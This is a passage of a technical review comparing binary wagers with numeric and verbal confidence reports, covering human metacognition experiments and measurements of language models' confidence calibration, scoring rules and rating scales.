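The payoffs cause trouble for both uses. At even odds the wager threshold is 0.5, and a pure guess on a two-option question is right half the time. A guesser who bets high therefore loses nothing on average, and anyone with even a slight hunch gains by doing so. Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, credit this argument to Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris, who concluded in 2008 that the best strategy in such experiments is always to bet high. Bets made this way would contain no information about confidence, so wagers at even odds are informative on two-option questions only because people do not bet optimally.

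People rarely wager optimally. Sandberg and colleagues cite a report by Schurger and Sher that only 2 of more than 100 participants adopted the optimal strategy, even when the experimenters encouraged high bets. Schurger and Sher attributed this to loss aversion, which gives a person with a weak hunch a good reason to bet low.

Fleming and Dolan tested this in 2010 by changing the stakes. Thirteen people saw four-letter strings flash briefly and decided whether each was a word, over 2,880 trials across two days. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block. The experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen trial per block so they could afford large stakes. They also varied how long the letters stayed on screen.

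As the high stake rose, people bet high less often after correct answers, although they recognised words just as well. Fleming and Dolan estimated that people weighted losses 2.74 times as heavily as gains on average, with individual values from 1.94 to 4.53. GY's 48% is therefore hard to interpret, because a different stake could have raised or lowered it. His bets after wrong answers would be a better comparison than the 50% expected from random betting.

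A higher threshold should lower the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together and leave discrimination much the same. To check, Fleming and Dolan calculated a version of d′ for the bets:

$$d'_w = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* and *F* are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the high bets, and *z* converts each into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. If people bet high equally often on right and wrong answers, the result is 0.

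For letters that were easier to see, discrimination stayed fairly stable as the stakes rose. But for the hardest ones it fell from 0.91 when the high stake was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10. If high and low bets were about equally common, 0.91 would correspond to high bets on 68% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones, and 0.50 to 60% and 40%. The model based on loss aversion did not predict this drop. Fleming and Dolan suggest that the prospect of a large bet may interfere with how people monitor their own performance. Their experiment could not establish the cause, but it does show that the size of the stakes can affect a measure of discrimination.

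### A bet with nothing to lose

*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) directly compared bets with verbal reports of confidence, using the letter-string task. 40 students bet one or two sweets on each judgment, while 30 others said after each one whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The experimenters defined guessing as having no more basis for an answer than flipping a coin.

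They also asked most of the students how much they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and then with a £100 prize. The less people were willing to pay, the worse their bets separated right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of 0.52). Those who used words instead of bets showed no such relationship. The groups had only 30 and 20 people, but the difference between the two correlations was statistically significant.

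Dienes and Seth then tried a method they call *no-loss gambling* with another 30 students:

1. The student decides whether a string of letters follows the rules.
2. The experimenter and the student shuffle two face-down cards, one marked "SWEET" and the other "NO SWEET", and the student picks one.
3. The student chooses whether to bet on the judgment or on the card.
4. If the judgment is correct, or the card says "SWEET", whichever the student chose, the student wins a sweet. Otherwise nothing happens.

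The card wins half the time, so students should bet on their own judgment whenever their credence is above 0.5. No-loss gambling is effectively a simple version of the matching-probability method with a lottery fixed at 50%, so attitude to risk should not affect the choice. Dienes and Seth suggest using other sets of cards to test other levels of confidence. With two winning cards out of three, for example, the threshold would be 0.67.

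| Choice after each judgment | Students | Accuracy | Share of low-confidence choices | Extra accuracy after high-confidence choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sweets | 40 | 65% | 63% | 10.5 points |
| "Guess" or "sure" | 30 | 67% | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Card or own judgment | 30 | 71% | 28% | 17 points |

In theory, people using any of the three methods should make the low-confidence choice only when they think their answer is no better than a coin flip. In practice, the share of low-confidence choices ranged from 28% to 63% across the methods. The students who could lose sweets were the most cautious. Willingness to pay for a lottery ticket had no detectable relationship with how well the no-loss bets tracked accuracy.

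The figures in the last column differ less. None of the differences between the methods was statistically significant, although the gap between the two kinds of bet came close. At the 95% level, the comparison rules out an advantage of more than 2 points for ordinary bets over words. Real money also seems to help little, since Persaud and colleagues found a difference of only 8 points with stakes of £1 and £2.

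Even with no-loss gambling, the students knew more than their bets showed. When they chose to bet on the card, which had a 50% chance of winning, instead of on their own judgments, those judgments were correct 58% of the time.

### Longer scales of bets and ratings

Bets with more than two stakes can record finer differences in confidence, if people use the extra stakes. Sandberg and colleagues flashed a circle, square, diamond or triangle on a screen for between 16 and 192 milliseconds. Three groups of 12 people responded on the same four-step bar, and only the labels and instructions differed. One group rated confidence from "not confident at all" to "very confident", another bet €5, €10, €15 or €20 of imaginary money, and the third rated how clearly they had seen the shape.

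People who bet mostly chose €5 or €20 and rarely chose €10 or €15. Those who bet €10 were about as accurate as those who bet €15 or €20, so the four stakes worked almost like a binary wager. In contrast, people who reported being "slightly confident" were less accurate than those who reported more confidence, at least for some brief exposures. Even so, one step up the scale predicted accuracy about equally well for bets and confidence ratings. Each step multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.9 for bets, 3.8 for confidence ratings and 6.3 for clarity ratings.

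Sandberg and colleagues think people favored the highest and lowest stakes because they treated the bets as a gambling game. But the payoffs alone may explain this pattern, since someone trying to win as much as possible at even odds has no reason to choose a middle stake.

Sandberg and colleagues also found that people who placed the lowest bet were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the lowest confidence rating and 28% for the lowest rating of clarity. Since guessing among four shapes gives 25%, they concluded that the bets missed the most knowledge. But someone who thinks they have a 42% chance of being right should place the lowest bet at even odds. The low bets may therefore have been a sensible response to the payoffs, even though they were a poor measure of whether people knew anything.

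Szczepanowski, Cichoń and colleagues (2020), in *Monetary Incentives Increase Metacognitive Confidence in Source Memory Performance*, reached a more favourable conclusion about bets. They asked 39 people with schizophrenia and 50 healthy people to perform some actions and imagine others, and later to say whether each action on a list was performed, imagined or new. About half of each group rated their confidence on a six-point scale. The others bet 5 to 30 imaginary złoty, also in six steps.

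When people mistook a new action for an old one, their average confidence was 3.9 out of 6 with bets and 4.6 with ratings. Other kinds of error showed similar differences. For correct answers, the averages were 5.0 and 5.3, not a significant difference. Szczepanowski and colleagues conclude that bets made people's judgments of their own memory more accurate. But they compared average confidence separately for each kind of answer and did not test whether bets separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings did. Their results fit the more modest conclusion that people are more cautious when they bet, which Dienes and Seth also found.

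More points on a rating scale do not always help. Dienes and Seth cite a 2003 study by Tunney and Shanks in which a two-way confidence choice was more sensitive than a continuous scale from 50% to 100%. A later comparison by Dienes found little difference between scales in how closely confidence followed accuracy. But accuracy does rise gradually along continuous scales, at least when people do well on the task overall, so people can make finer distinctions than "guess" and "sure". The order of the questions may matter as much as the number of points. Jimenez and colleagues describe an experiment in which clarity ratings captured the most knowledge when people gave them after identifying the stimulus, while confidence ratings captured the most when people gave them before.

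#### Betting that an answer is wrong

A low bet can mean that a person has no idea whether an answer is right, or that they have just realised it is wrong. Moreira, Rollwage and colleagues (2018), in *Post-decision wagering after perceptual judgments reveals bi-directional certainty readouts*, separated these cases with a six-step wager. On some trials, people bet before deciding, so their bets could reflect only how hard they expected the task to be and how boldly they usually bet. With these early bets as a baseline, bets placed after the decision showed certainty of being right if they were higher and certainty of being wrong if they were lower.

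On easier trials, people were more often certain that they were right and more often certain that they were wrong, and they bet faster in both cases. This suggests that the lowest bets didn't simply reflect confusion, which should be less common on easier trials. Certainty of being wrong was especially common among people whose bets showed more information about their accuracy than their original decisions did. Bets can contain this extra information if people keep processing what they saw after they answer.

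### Which findings depend on human motives

Some of these results depend on how people feel about winning and losing. Without loss aversion or a similar attitude to risk, raising the high stake at even odds should not make people bet low more often, and their bets should have little to do with what they would pay for a lottery ticket. An agent without such attitudes might bet differently from the people in these experiments.

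Real losses do not seem necessary to make people cautious, though, and the idea of a gamble may be enough. Participants in the experiments by Sandberg and by Szczepanowski bet imaginary money, and Szczepanowski's participants still expressed less confidence in their errors than people who gave ratings.

Other results would hold for any agent that tries to win as much as possible. At even odds, it would bet high on almost every two-choice question and ignore intermediate stakes. With only two stakes, it cannot show whether it doubts its answer or is certain the answer is wrong. These limits come from the payoffs and the available responses, whatever the agent wants or feels. Betting well doesn't require human motives either. Dienes and Seth cite earlier work in which simple machine-learning algorithms learned to place advantageous bets.

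## What is lost when confidence is recorded as high or low

A high or low bet records only whether the agent's credence was above or below the wager threshold. How much this leaves out depends on where the threshold lies and what the record is for.

### Four hundred answers and one threshold

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 400 answers, 100 at each of the credences 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. It gets 55, 65, 85 and 95 of them right, or 300 in total, so its accuracy is 75%. If it reports its credences as numbers, the AUROC is 0.733.

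Another useful measure is *resolution*, the variance of accuracy across groups of answers with different confidence. The accuracies of the four groups differ from the overall accuracy by 20, 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, so the resolution is 0.025. Always reporting 75% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Calibrated credences lower that score by an amount equal to their resolution, so the score here is 0.1625.

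Now suppose the model bets instead, with payoffs that put the threshold *t* at 0.75. It bets high on the 200 answers with credences of 0.85 or 0.95 and gets 180 of them right. It bets low on the other 200 and gets 120 right. The hit rate H is 180/300, or 0.60, and the false-alarm rate F is 20/100, or 0.20.

With only two levels, a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one when the first has a high bet and the second a low one, which happens with probability H(1 − F). Pairs with the same bet count half. Adding the two gives

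$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + H - F}{2}$$

| Record | High bets right | Low bets right | H | F | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four credences | – | – | – | – | 0.733 | 0.0250 |
| Bets, *t* = 0.75 | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.0225 |
| Bets, *t* = 0.9 | 95% | 68% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.633 | 0.0133 |
| Bets, *t* = 0.5 | 75% | No low bets | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.75, the bets keep 90% of the resolution. At 0.9 they keep 53%, and at 0.5 they keep none because every bet is high. In this example, a badly placed threshold loses more resolution than having only two levels does.

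An ordinary bet at even odds would produce the last row if the model maximised expected points. If losses counted double for the model, its bets would match the second row.

The example favors the binary wager because no credences lie near the middle of the range. If they were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the best single threshold would keep 75% of the resolution and a threshold of 0.9 would keep 48%. The loss from recording only two levels (25%) would then be about equal to the further loss from using 0.9 instead of the best threshold (27%). The experimenter also has to choose the threshold before knowing where the model's credences lie.

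### What one bit cannot show

The bets do not provide a calibration curve, which plots accuracy against stated confidence. With *t* at 0.75, an overconfident model with a credence of 0.7 in the two weaker groups of answers and 0.99 in the two stronger ones would place the same 400 bets as the calibrated model. Bets reveal only large errors. If fewer than 75% of the high bets were right, a model that followed the payoffs must have been overconfident about them.

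*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this gap in terms of scoring rules. A score based on a single threshold is proper, because no report has a better expected score than the honest one. But it is not strictly proper, because any other number on the same side of the threshold has the same expected score.

Bets also fix the cut-off between high and low confidence in advance. Someone who wants the 100 most reliable answers can use the numbers to pick a group that is 95% right. With bets, they can only take any 100 of the 200 high ones, and about 90% of those will be right. If they want to discard the worst 100 answers instead, the remaining answers will be 82% right using the numbers and 80% right using the bets.

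Recording confidence as high or low also makes it harder to combine the confidence of several models. If two models have independent evidence for an answer that started at even odds, and each gives it a probability of 0.8, multiplying the odds gives a combined probability of 0.94. If each gives it 0.95, the result is 0.997. With a threshold of 0.75, both cases would be recorded as two high bets.

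Recording only high or low bets can also hide the use of a wrong rule for combining probabilities. The right rule depends on what the probabilities mean. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares rules for combining reports of 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging gives 0.55, which is right if the two numbers belong to alternative readings of a question and only one reading applies. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63. If the numbers are the chances that two independent attempts succeed, the chance that at least one does is 0.86. At a threshold of 0.5, all three results lead to a high bet.

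#### Caution or poor discrimination?

A single pair of H and F cannot cleanly distinguish a cautious model from one that is bad at recognising its errors. In the 400-answer example, the AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.633 when the model became more cautious, although its credences stayed the same.

Fleming and Dolan's *d′w*, the difference between the z-scores of H and F, is meant to correct for caution. Here it is 0.78 at a threshold of 0.6, 1.09 at 0.75 and 1.17 at 0.9. It stays constant across thresholds only if confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

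Cacioli found that the spread of a language model's confidence often differs between right and wrong answers. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, using TriviaQA questions. Across four open-weight models, the spread for wrong answers ranged from 0.78 times the spread for right answers in Mistral-7B to 1.18 times in the base version of Llama-3-8B.

Suppose these models bet high whenever that signal passed a cut-off. Cacioli's fitted curves imply that, with a lenient cut-off that let through half of the wrong answers, Llama would bet high on 95% of its right answers and Mistral on 84%. With a strict cut-off that let through only 5% of the wrong answers, the figures would be 37% for Llama and 39% for Mistral. Llama has the higher AUROC, 0.847 against 0.792, but an experimenter who saw only the bets made with the strict cut-off would rank Mistral above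 Llama.

Counting how often a model's self-assessment is correct is an even worse measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash assessed itself correctly on 90.7% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 81.9%. But Gemini answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by claiming to know everything. The figures imply that Gemini claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 53% for Claude. Gemini's *d′w* was also lower, at 0.68 against Claude's 0.95.

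### A probability is a bundle of wagers

From a stated probability, an experimenter can work out how an agent that maximises expected value would bet at every threshold, not just one. The Brier score can therefore also be read as the total loss from all those bets.

An agent can be offered a series of bets, one for each threshold *t* between 0 and 1. At threshold *t*, betting high instead of low gains an extra 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses an extra *t* if it is wrong. An agent that reports confidence *p* bets high at every threshold below *p* and low at every threshold above it.

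If the answer is right, the agent's mistakes are the low bets at thresholds above *p*. Each one misses a gain of 1 − *t*, and twice their sum is

$$2\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2$$

If the answer is wrong, its mistakes are the high bets at thresholds below *p*, each of which loses *t*:

$$2\int_0^p t\,dt = p^2$$

An agent's Brier penalty reflects the gains it misses when it is right and the bets it loses when it is wrong. For example, if it reports 0.61 and is right, it misses some gains at thresholds from 0.61 to 1, for a penalty of 0.15. If it is wrong, it loses every bet at thresholds from 0 to 0.61, for a penalty of 0.37.

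*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work by Shuford and others in 1966, although it states the result without the factor of 2. It also shows that log loss, another common score for probabilities, adds up the same bets with different weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss weights each threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). A mistake at a threshold of 0.99 therefore counts about 25 times as much as an equally costly one at 0.5.

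The bundle also shows which users are worse off when a model gives bets instead of numbers. In the 400-answer example, suppose a user knows from past results that high bets at *t* = 0.75 are right 90% of the time and low bets 60%. Treating these rates as probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.1625 for the full credences. The whole difference comes from users whose own thresholds lie between 0.55 and 0.65 or between 0.85 and 0.95, because all other users would make the same decisions with either record.

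Using the right threshold for each decision matters much more. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that choosing the threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is, instead of at random, reduces the average loss from the mean absolute error of the probabilities to their Brier score. For the 400 answers, this halves the average loss, from 0.325 to 0.1625.

Some of the thresholds that the Brier score averages over may be irrelevant to a user. Critics of its use in medicine have objected that it includes trade-offs no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. If that range is narrow and the wager threshold lies inside it, a binary wager could be a good substitute for a numeric confidence.

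### BAS: scoring confidence by what it is good for

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, apply the same idea to language models that can decline to answer. BAS stands for Behavioral Alignment Score. At each threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and declining earns nothing, the same payoffs as in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The researchers take the confidence *s* that the model reports and assume that it answers whenever *s* is at least *t*. Averaging over all thresholds gives

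$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A model with credence *p* that states confidence *s* has an expected BAS of *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* equals *p*. BAS therefore rewards honest reporting, as the Brier score does, but it puts more weight on high thresholds, where mistakes are penalized heavily. If a model raises its confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99%, its Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while its BAS falls from −1.4 to −3.6.

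In one of the paper's examples, two models each give two right and two wrong answers. The first reports 70% confidence in each right answer and 30% in each wrong one. The second reports 90% in each right answer, and 99% and 1% in the two wrong ones. The average gap between confidence and outcome is 0.30 for both models, but the first has a BAS of 0.32 and the second has a BAS of −0.45, almost entirely because of the error at 99%.

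The same thing happens with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium both had an expected calibration error of about 68% and ranked their answers about equally well. Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave confidence close to 100% on more of its wrong answers.

A model that always declines scores 0. All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested on SimpleQA scored below that, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, scored −0.48. Anyone who used the models' stated confidence to decide when to accept an answer would, on average, have done better by accepting none. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, every model had a positive score. Using held-out questions to adjust Llama's stated confidence on SimpleQA raised its score from −2.97 to 0.02, hardly better than declining every question.

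A few extreme reports can dominate BAS. A wrong answer at 99% scores −3.6, one at 99.9% scores −5.9, and one at 100% would score minus infinity, so the result depends on how finely a model expresses near-certainty. BAS, the Brier score and log loss all add up the losses from the same bets with different weights, so all three have a basis in decision theory, although Wu and colleagues list this as something that sets BAS apart. BAS is best seen as a choice of weights for people who fear confident errors more than missed opportunities. It calculates decisions from the model's reported confidence, so it does not test whether the model would place those bets itself.

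### Getting a graded score back from bets

An experimenter who prefers bets can still recover finer differences in confidence by varying the odds, repeating the bet, or reading the probabilities the model assigns to betting high and low.

#### Varying the odds

In the 400-answer example, offering three bets on each answer, at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, would separate all four groups and restore the full AUROC and resolution. An experimenter can also choose each threshold based on the previous bet, halving the remaining range each time. Seven such bets narrow a credence to a range of less than one percentage point.

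Loss aversion would still distort the credences the experimenter infers. If the model weighed losses twice as heavily as gains, it would take only the first bet on an answer with a credence of 0.85, as if its credence were between 0.6 and 0.75. Answers with credences of 0.55 and 0.65 would become indistinguishable, although the remaining groups would stay in the right order. Varying the odds therefore recovers the ranking of answers more reliably than it recovers their probabilities.

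#### Repeating the bet

A language model's output is partly random, so the experimenter can ask for the same bet many times and use the share of high bets as a score. Suppose the model's credence varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold for betting high is 0.75. The model would then bet high 2%, 16%, 84% and 98% of the time on the four groups, which is enough to tell them apart. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it would bet low almost every time on the first two groups and high almost every time on the other two, so repeating the bet would not help distinguish the groups within each pair.

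The share of high bets also can't be read as a credence. If the model bets high on an answer half the time, its credence in that answer is near the threshold for betting high, whether that threshold is 0.5 or 0.9.

Real models may vary too little for this to help. In *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026) asked models whether a company's share price would rise or fall after a news story. The five predictions sampled for each case all agreed in 96% to 98% of cases, even though the predictions were right only about half the time. These were predictions rather than bets, but the same problem would arise if a model placed the same bet every time.

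#### Reading the probabilities of the two options

If the experimenter can see the model's token probabilities, one response may be enough. For a yes-or-no self-assessment, Park and colleagues calculate

$$D = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The same formula would work for "high" and "low". Two models that output "yes" with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same written answer but have different values of *D*.

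Park and colleagues used this measure to check a training method that rewarded only yes-or-no answers. They made many copies of a model, each with a little random noise added to its parameters, and tested each copy on trivia questions and on whether it knew the answers. A copy earned one point for answering a question correctly and another for correctly reporting whether it knew the answer. They moved the model's parameters towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeated the process. The point for a correct answer removes the incentive to get questions wrong on purpose and then truthfully deny knowing the answer.

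For a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the AUROC of *D* rose from 0.601 to about 0.75, so training on binary answers also improved the graded signal behind them.

In the published figures, as in the 400-answer example, the written yes-or-no answers lost much more of the signal when the model's dividing line was badly placed. Before training, the model said "yes" to only 18% of the questions, with a hit rate of 0.23 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, so the AUROC of its written answers was just 0.54. After training, it said "yes" about half the time, and their AUROC was 0.70.

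The two-token probability can also need rescaling. The models in Singh and Rezaeimanesh's experiment usually gave the predicted direction a probability of about 0.97 or 0.98, although their predictions were barely better than coin flips. Dividing the difference between the two options' scores by a constant fitted on earlier data reduced the calibration error from about 0.47 to 0.03 or 0.04. With a bet, the experimenter would also have to work out how the probability of "high" relates to credence, because that relation depends on the payoffs.

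Binary answers do have one advantage, because they avoid the habits people and models have with longer scales. Park and colleagues mention the tendency to stay near the middle, and the next section describes how few of the available numbers models use.

### When a ranking is enough

Some decisions depend only on how the answers rank by confidence. If a company can check only 10% of a model's answers, it should check those with the least confidence, whether the model rates them 20% or 70%. Other decisions, such as how much money to risk, depend on the confidence level itself.

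Singh and Rezaeimanesh separate these uses in their experiment with financial news. If a trader acts on a fixed share of the predictions, starting with the most confident, rescaling the confidence cannot change which ones are chosen. The most that this selection can add to accuracy depends on the resolution of the confidence scores and the share φ of predictions kept:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{resolution} \times \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}}$$

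If someone keeps half of the 400 answers in the earlier example, the limit on the gain is 15.8 percentage points with the full credences and 15 with bets at a threshold of 0.75. The actual gain is 15 points in both cases, from 75% to 90%, so the full credences have no advantage here.

The nine models in the main test reported their confidence as a number, *C*, and the researchers made each investment proportional to 2*C* − 1, the same form as the Kelly rule for even odds. They then replaced *C* with the accuracy that each level of confidence had achieved in 2021 and adjusted the overall scale of investment to match. In 2022 and 2023, this raised the annual return, after a deduction for risk, by 9.2 percentage points. A simpler version, which amounts to a binary wager, invested equal amounts whenever the estimated accuracy was above 50% and nothing otherwise. This raised the return by only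 3.9 points.

This suggests that more than half of the benefit came from the size of the bets, but the evidence is weak. The models predicted the next day's direction correctly 50% to 52% of the time, while always choosing the more common direction would have been right 53.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the records of which predictions had been correct and refitted the system, most of the 9.2-point gain remained, so much of it did not come from information about accuracy. When both systems adjusted their investments each month to keep risk steady, the gain fell to 1.6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

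## How models use numeric and verbal confidence scales

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 possible reports, but a model that uses only a few of them may reveal little more about its confidence than a high or low bet would. Researchers have counted the numbers that models write and tested whether changing the scale, the wording or the training improves the reports.

### A few favourite numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). The models answered each question and then gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

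| Model | Most common report | Share of top three reports | Distinct values | Entropy (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 1.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 1.01 | 0.74 |

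Entropy measures how varied the reports are. It would be 6.66 bits if a model used all 101 percentage values equally often, and 1 bit if a model bet high half the time and low the other half. By this measure, some models' percentages were hardly more varied than high and low bets.

The AUROC values suggest that the reports still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the figures for Gemini are inconsistent. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, compared with 78% overall. It rated so many answers 100 that even a perfect ordering of the rest would give an AUROC of at most about 0.62, but the reported value is 0.79. The shares in the table also imply an entropy of at least 1.16 bits, but the reported value is 0.95. The clustering is too strong for such errors to explain, but they are a reason for some caution about the AUROC values.

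Dai and Wang think models favour round numbers because such numbers are common in their training text. In two open-weight models, multiples of five had more than 92% of the probability among the most likely tokens when the model was about to write its confidence. Making the output more random reduced the rounding only a little. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, 88% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five. These results fit the explanation, but nobody varied the training text to test it.

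Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found the same pattern in their Amazon study, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B classified the sentiment of sentences in the SST-2 dataset, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%.

Having so few confidence values makes it hard to choose a cut-off. A user could get 97.9% accuracy by discarding the least confident 23.6% of the classifications, but would have to discard 39.7% to reach 98%, because the model reported no confidence values between those two cut-offs.

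If the token probabilities are available, they can fill these gaps. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each digit of the reported number with the average of all possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and is certain that the second is 5. Its adjusted confidence is 92. On SST-2 this method produced 630 distinct values instead of eight, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the classifications. The extra values gave users more cut-offs to choose from, but the ranking improved only slightly, with average AUROC across four datasets rising from 0.661 to 0.670.

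#### How ties can flatter a method

Clustered reports can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as a user discards the least confident answers. A larger area under the curve is better, and by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user has discarded every answer.

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and assigns every answer the same confidence. A user can then only keep all the answers or discard them all. If a researcher draws a straight line between those two points, as if accuracy rose steadily from one to the other, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.85. If the curve stays flat until the next point the user can reach, the area is 0.70. The flat curve is correct because no confidence cut-off would give the user the accuracies in between.

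In the Amazon study, the choice between straight lines and steps moved one method from first of five to last. That method asked for the same classification four times and used the level of agreement as confidence, so it had very few possible values. Its average area was 0.808 with straight lines and 0.683 with steps. Using the probability of the class label gave 0.723 either way, because that score has almost no ties. A binary wager has more ties than any of these methods, so the problem would be worst when comparing bets with percentages.

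### Whether a shorter scale works better

A shorter scale might lose nothing if models use only a few values. Dai and Wang repeated their questions with four shorter scales and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. They converted each report to a fraction of its scale, so that 19 out of 20 became 0.95. They concluded that the 0–20 scale worked best and the 0–5 scale worst.

The main measure was meta-d′, along with its ratio to d′. A report counted as high confidence if it was above a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. The last two columns of the table show which reports pass each cutoff. The ECE column gives the average of the published values for the six main models.

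| Scale | Meta-d′ | Ratio to d′ | ECE | High with a cut of 0.9 | High with a cut of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

#### What the cut does to the result

Dai and Wang's formula makes their meta-d′ the same as the *d′w* that Fleming and Dolan calculated for bets, with reports above the cut counted as high bets. The measure reduces every scale to high and low reports, so it can't show whether 21 levels hold more information than six. It can only show how well the reports above the cut separate right answers from wrong ones.

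Whether a model's confidence counts as high or low can depend on the scale. With a cutoff of 0.9, a model that is 95% sure can write 95 on the 0–100 scale, which counts as high. On the 0–10 scale, it must choose between 9 and 10, and a 9 counts as low.

Suppose the calibrated model from the previous section's 400-answer example rounds its credences to the nearest number on the scale. With a cut of 0.9, it gets the same score on a 0–5 scale as on a 0–100 scale, because it writes 5 for exactly the answers it would rate 95. On a 0–10 scale, if it writes 9 for those answers, it has no high-confidence reports and its score is zero.

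Moving the threshold could therefore account for the whole pattern. Raising it for the same 400 answers increased this measure by up to 0.39, while the best and worst scales differ by only 0.25. Dai and Wang do not state which of the two thresholds their tables use, and they report AUROC, which needs no threshold, only for the 0–100 scale.

The ratio also has problems. Dai and Wang calculate d′, like meta-d′, from the confidence reports. It also requires a two-way choice, which neither four-choice questions nor open mathematics problems offer. Their figures for LLaMA-4 Maverick imply a d′ of 2.01 with the 0–100 scale and 1.82 with the 0–10 scale, although its accuracy barely changed. As a result, Maverick scores better with 0–10 on the ratio but with 0–100 on meta-d′.

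#### Evidence that does not depend on the cut

ECE, which uses no cut, was lowest with the 0–20 scale for all six models. This supports the shorter scale, but much of the advantage seems to come from how ECE groups reports into bins. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with the 0–100 scale and 0.054 with the 0–20 scale when bins had equal width. When bins held equal numbers of answers, the values were 0.051 and 0.048. For Maverick, the same change in binning reduced the 0–20 scale's advantage from 0.033 to 0.003.

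The shorter scale made the reports more varied. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, and the share that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%. The added variation is useful only if it tracks accuracy.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen3-8B to report calibrated confidence in four formats, which can be compared by AUROC. The table gives results for mathematics, which the model was trained on, and for eight other question sets, which mostly tested general knowledge and reading.

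| Format | Levels | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 3 | 0.796 | 0.677 |
| 0–9 | 10 | 0.841 | 0.694 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 21 | 0.861 | 0.712 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

AUROC rose as the number of levels increased from three to 21, then hardly changed. This agrees with Dai and Wang that very short scales do worse and that 101 levels are more than necessary. It does not support the stronger claim that 21 levels do better than 101. However, the model was trained specifically for each format, so a model without that training might behave differently.

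### Scales with unusual limits

A model that used a confidence scale correctly would spread its reports over whatever range the prompt gave it. Dai and Wang tested this by raising the lower limit. On a scale from 60 to 100, for example, the prompt defined 60 as no confidence at all.

The models mostly failed to adapt to changes in the scale's range. On the 0–100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's confidence reports covered about 12 points. On the 60–100 scale, they covered about three points near the top, and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. Raising the lower limit from 0 to 20 made little difference.

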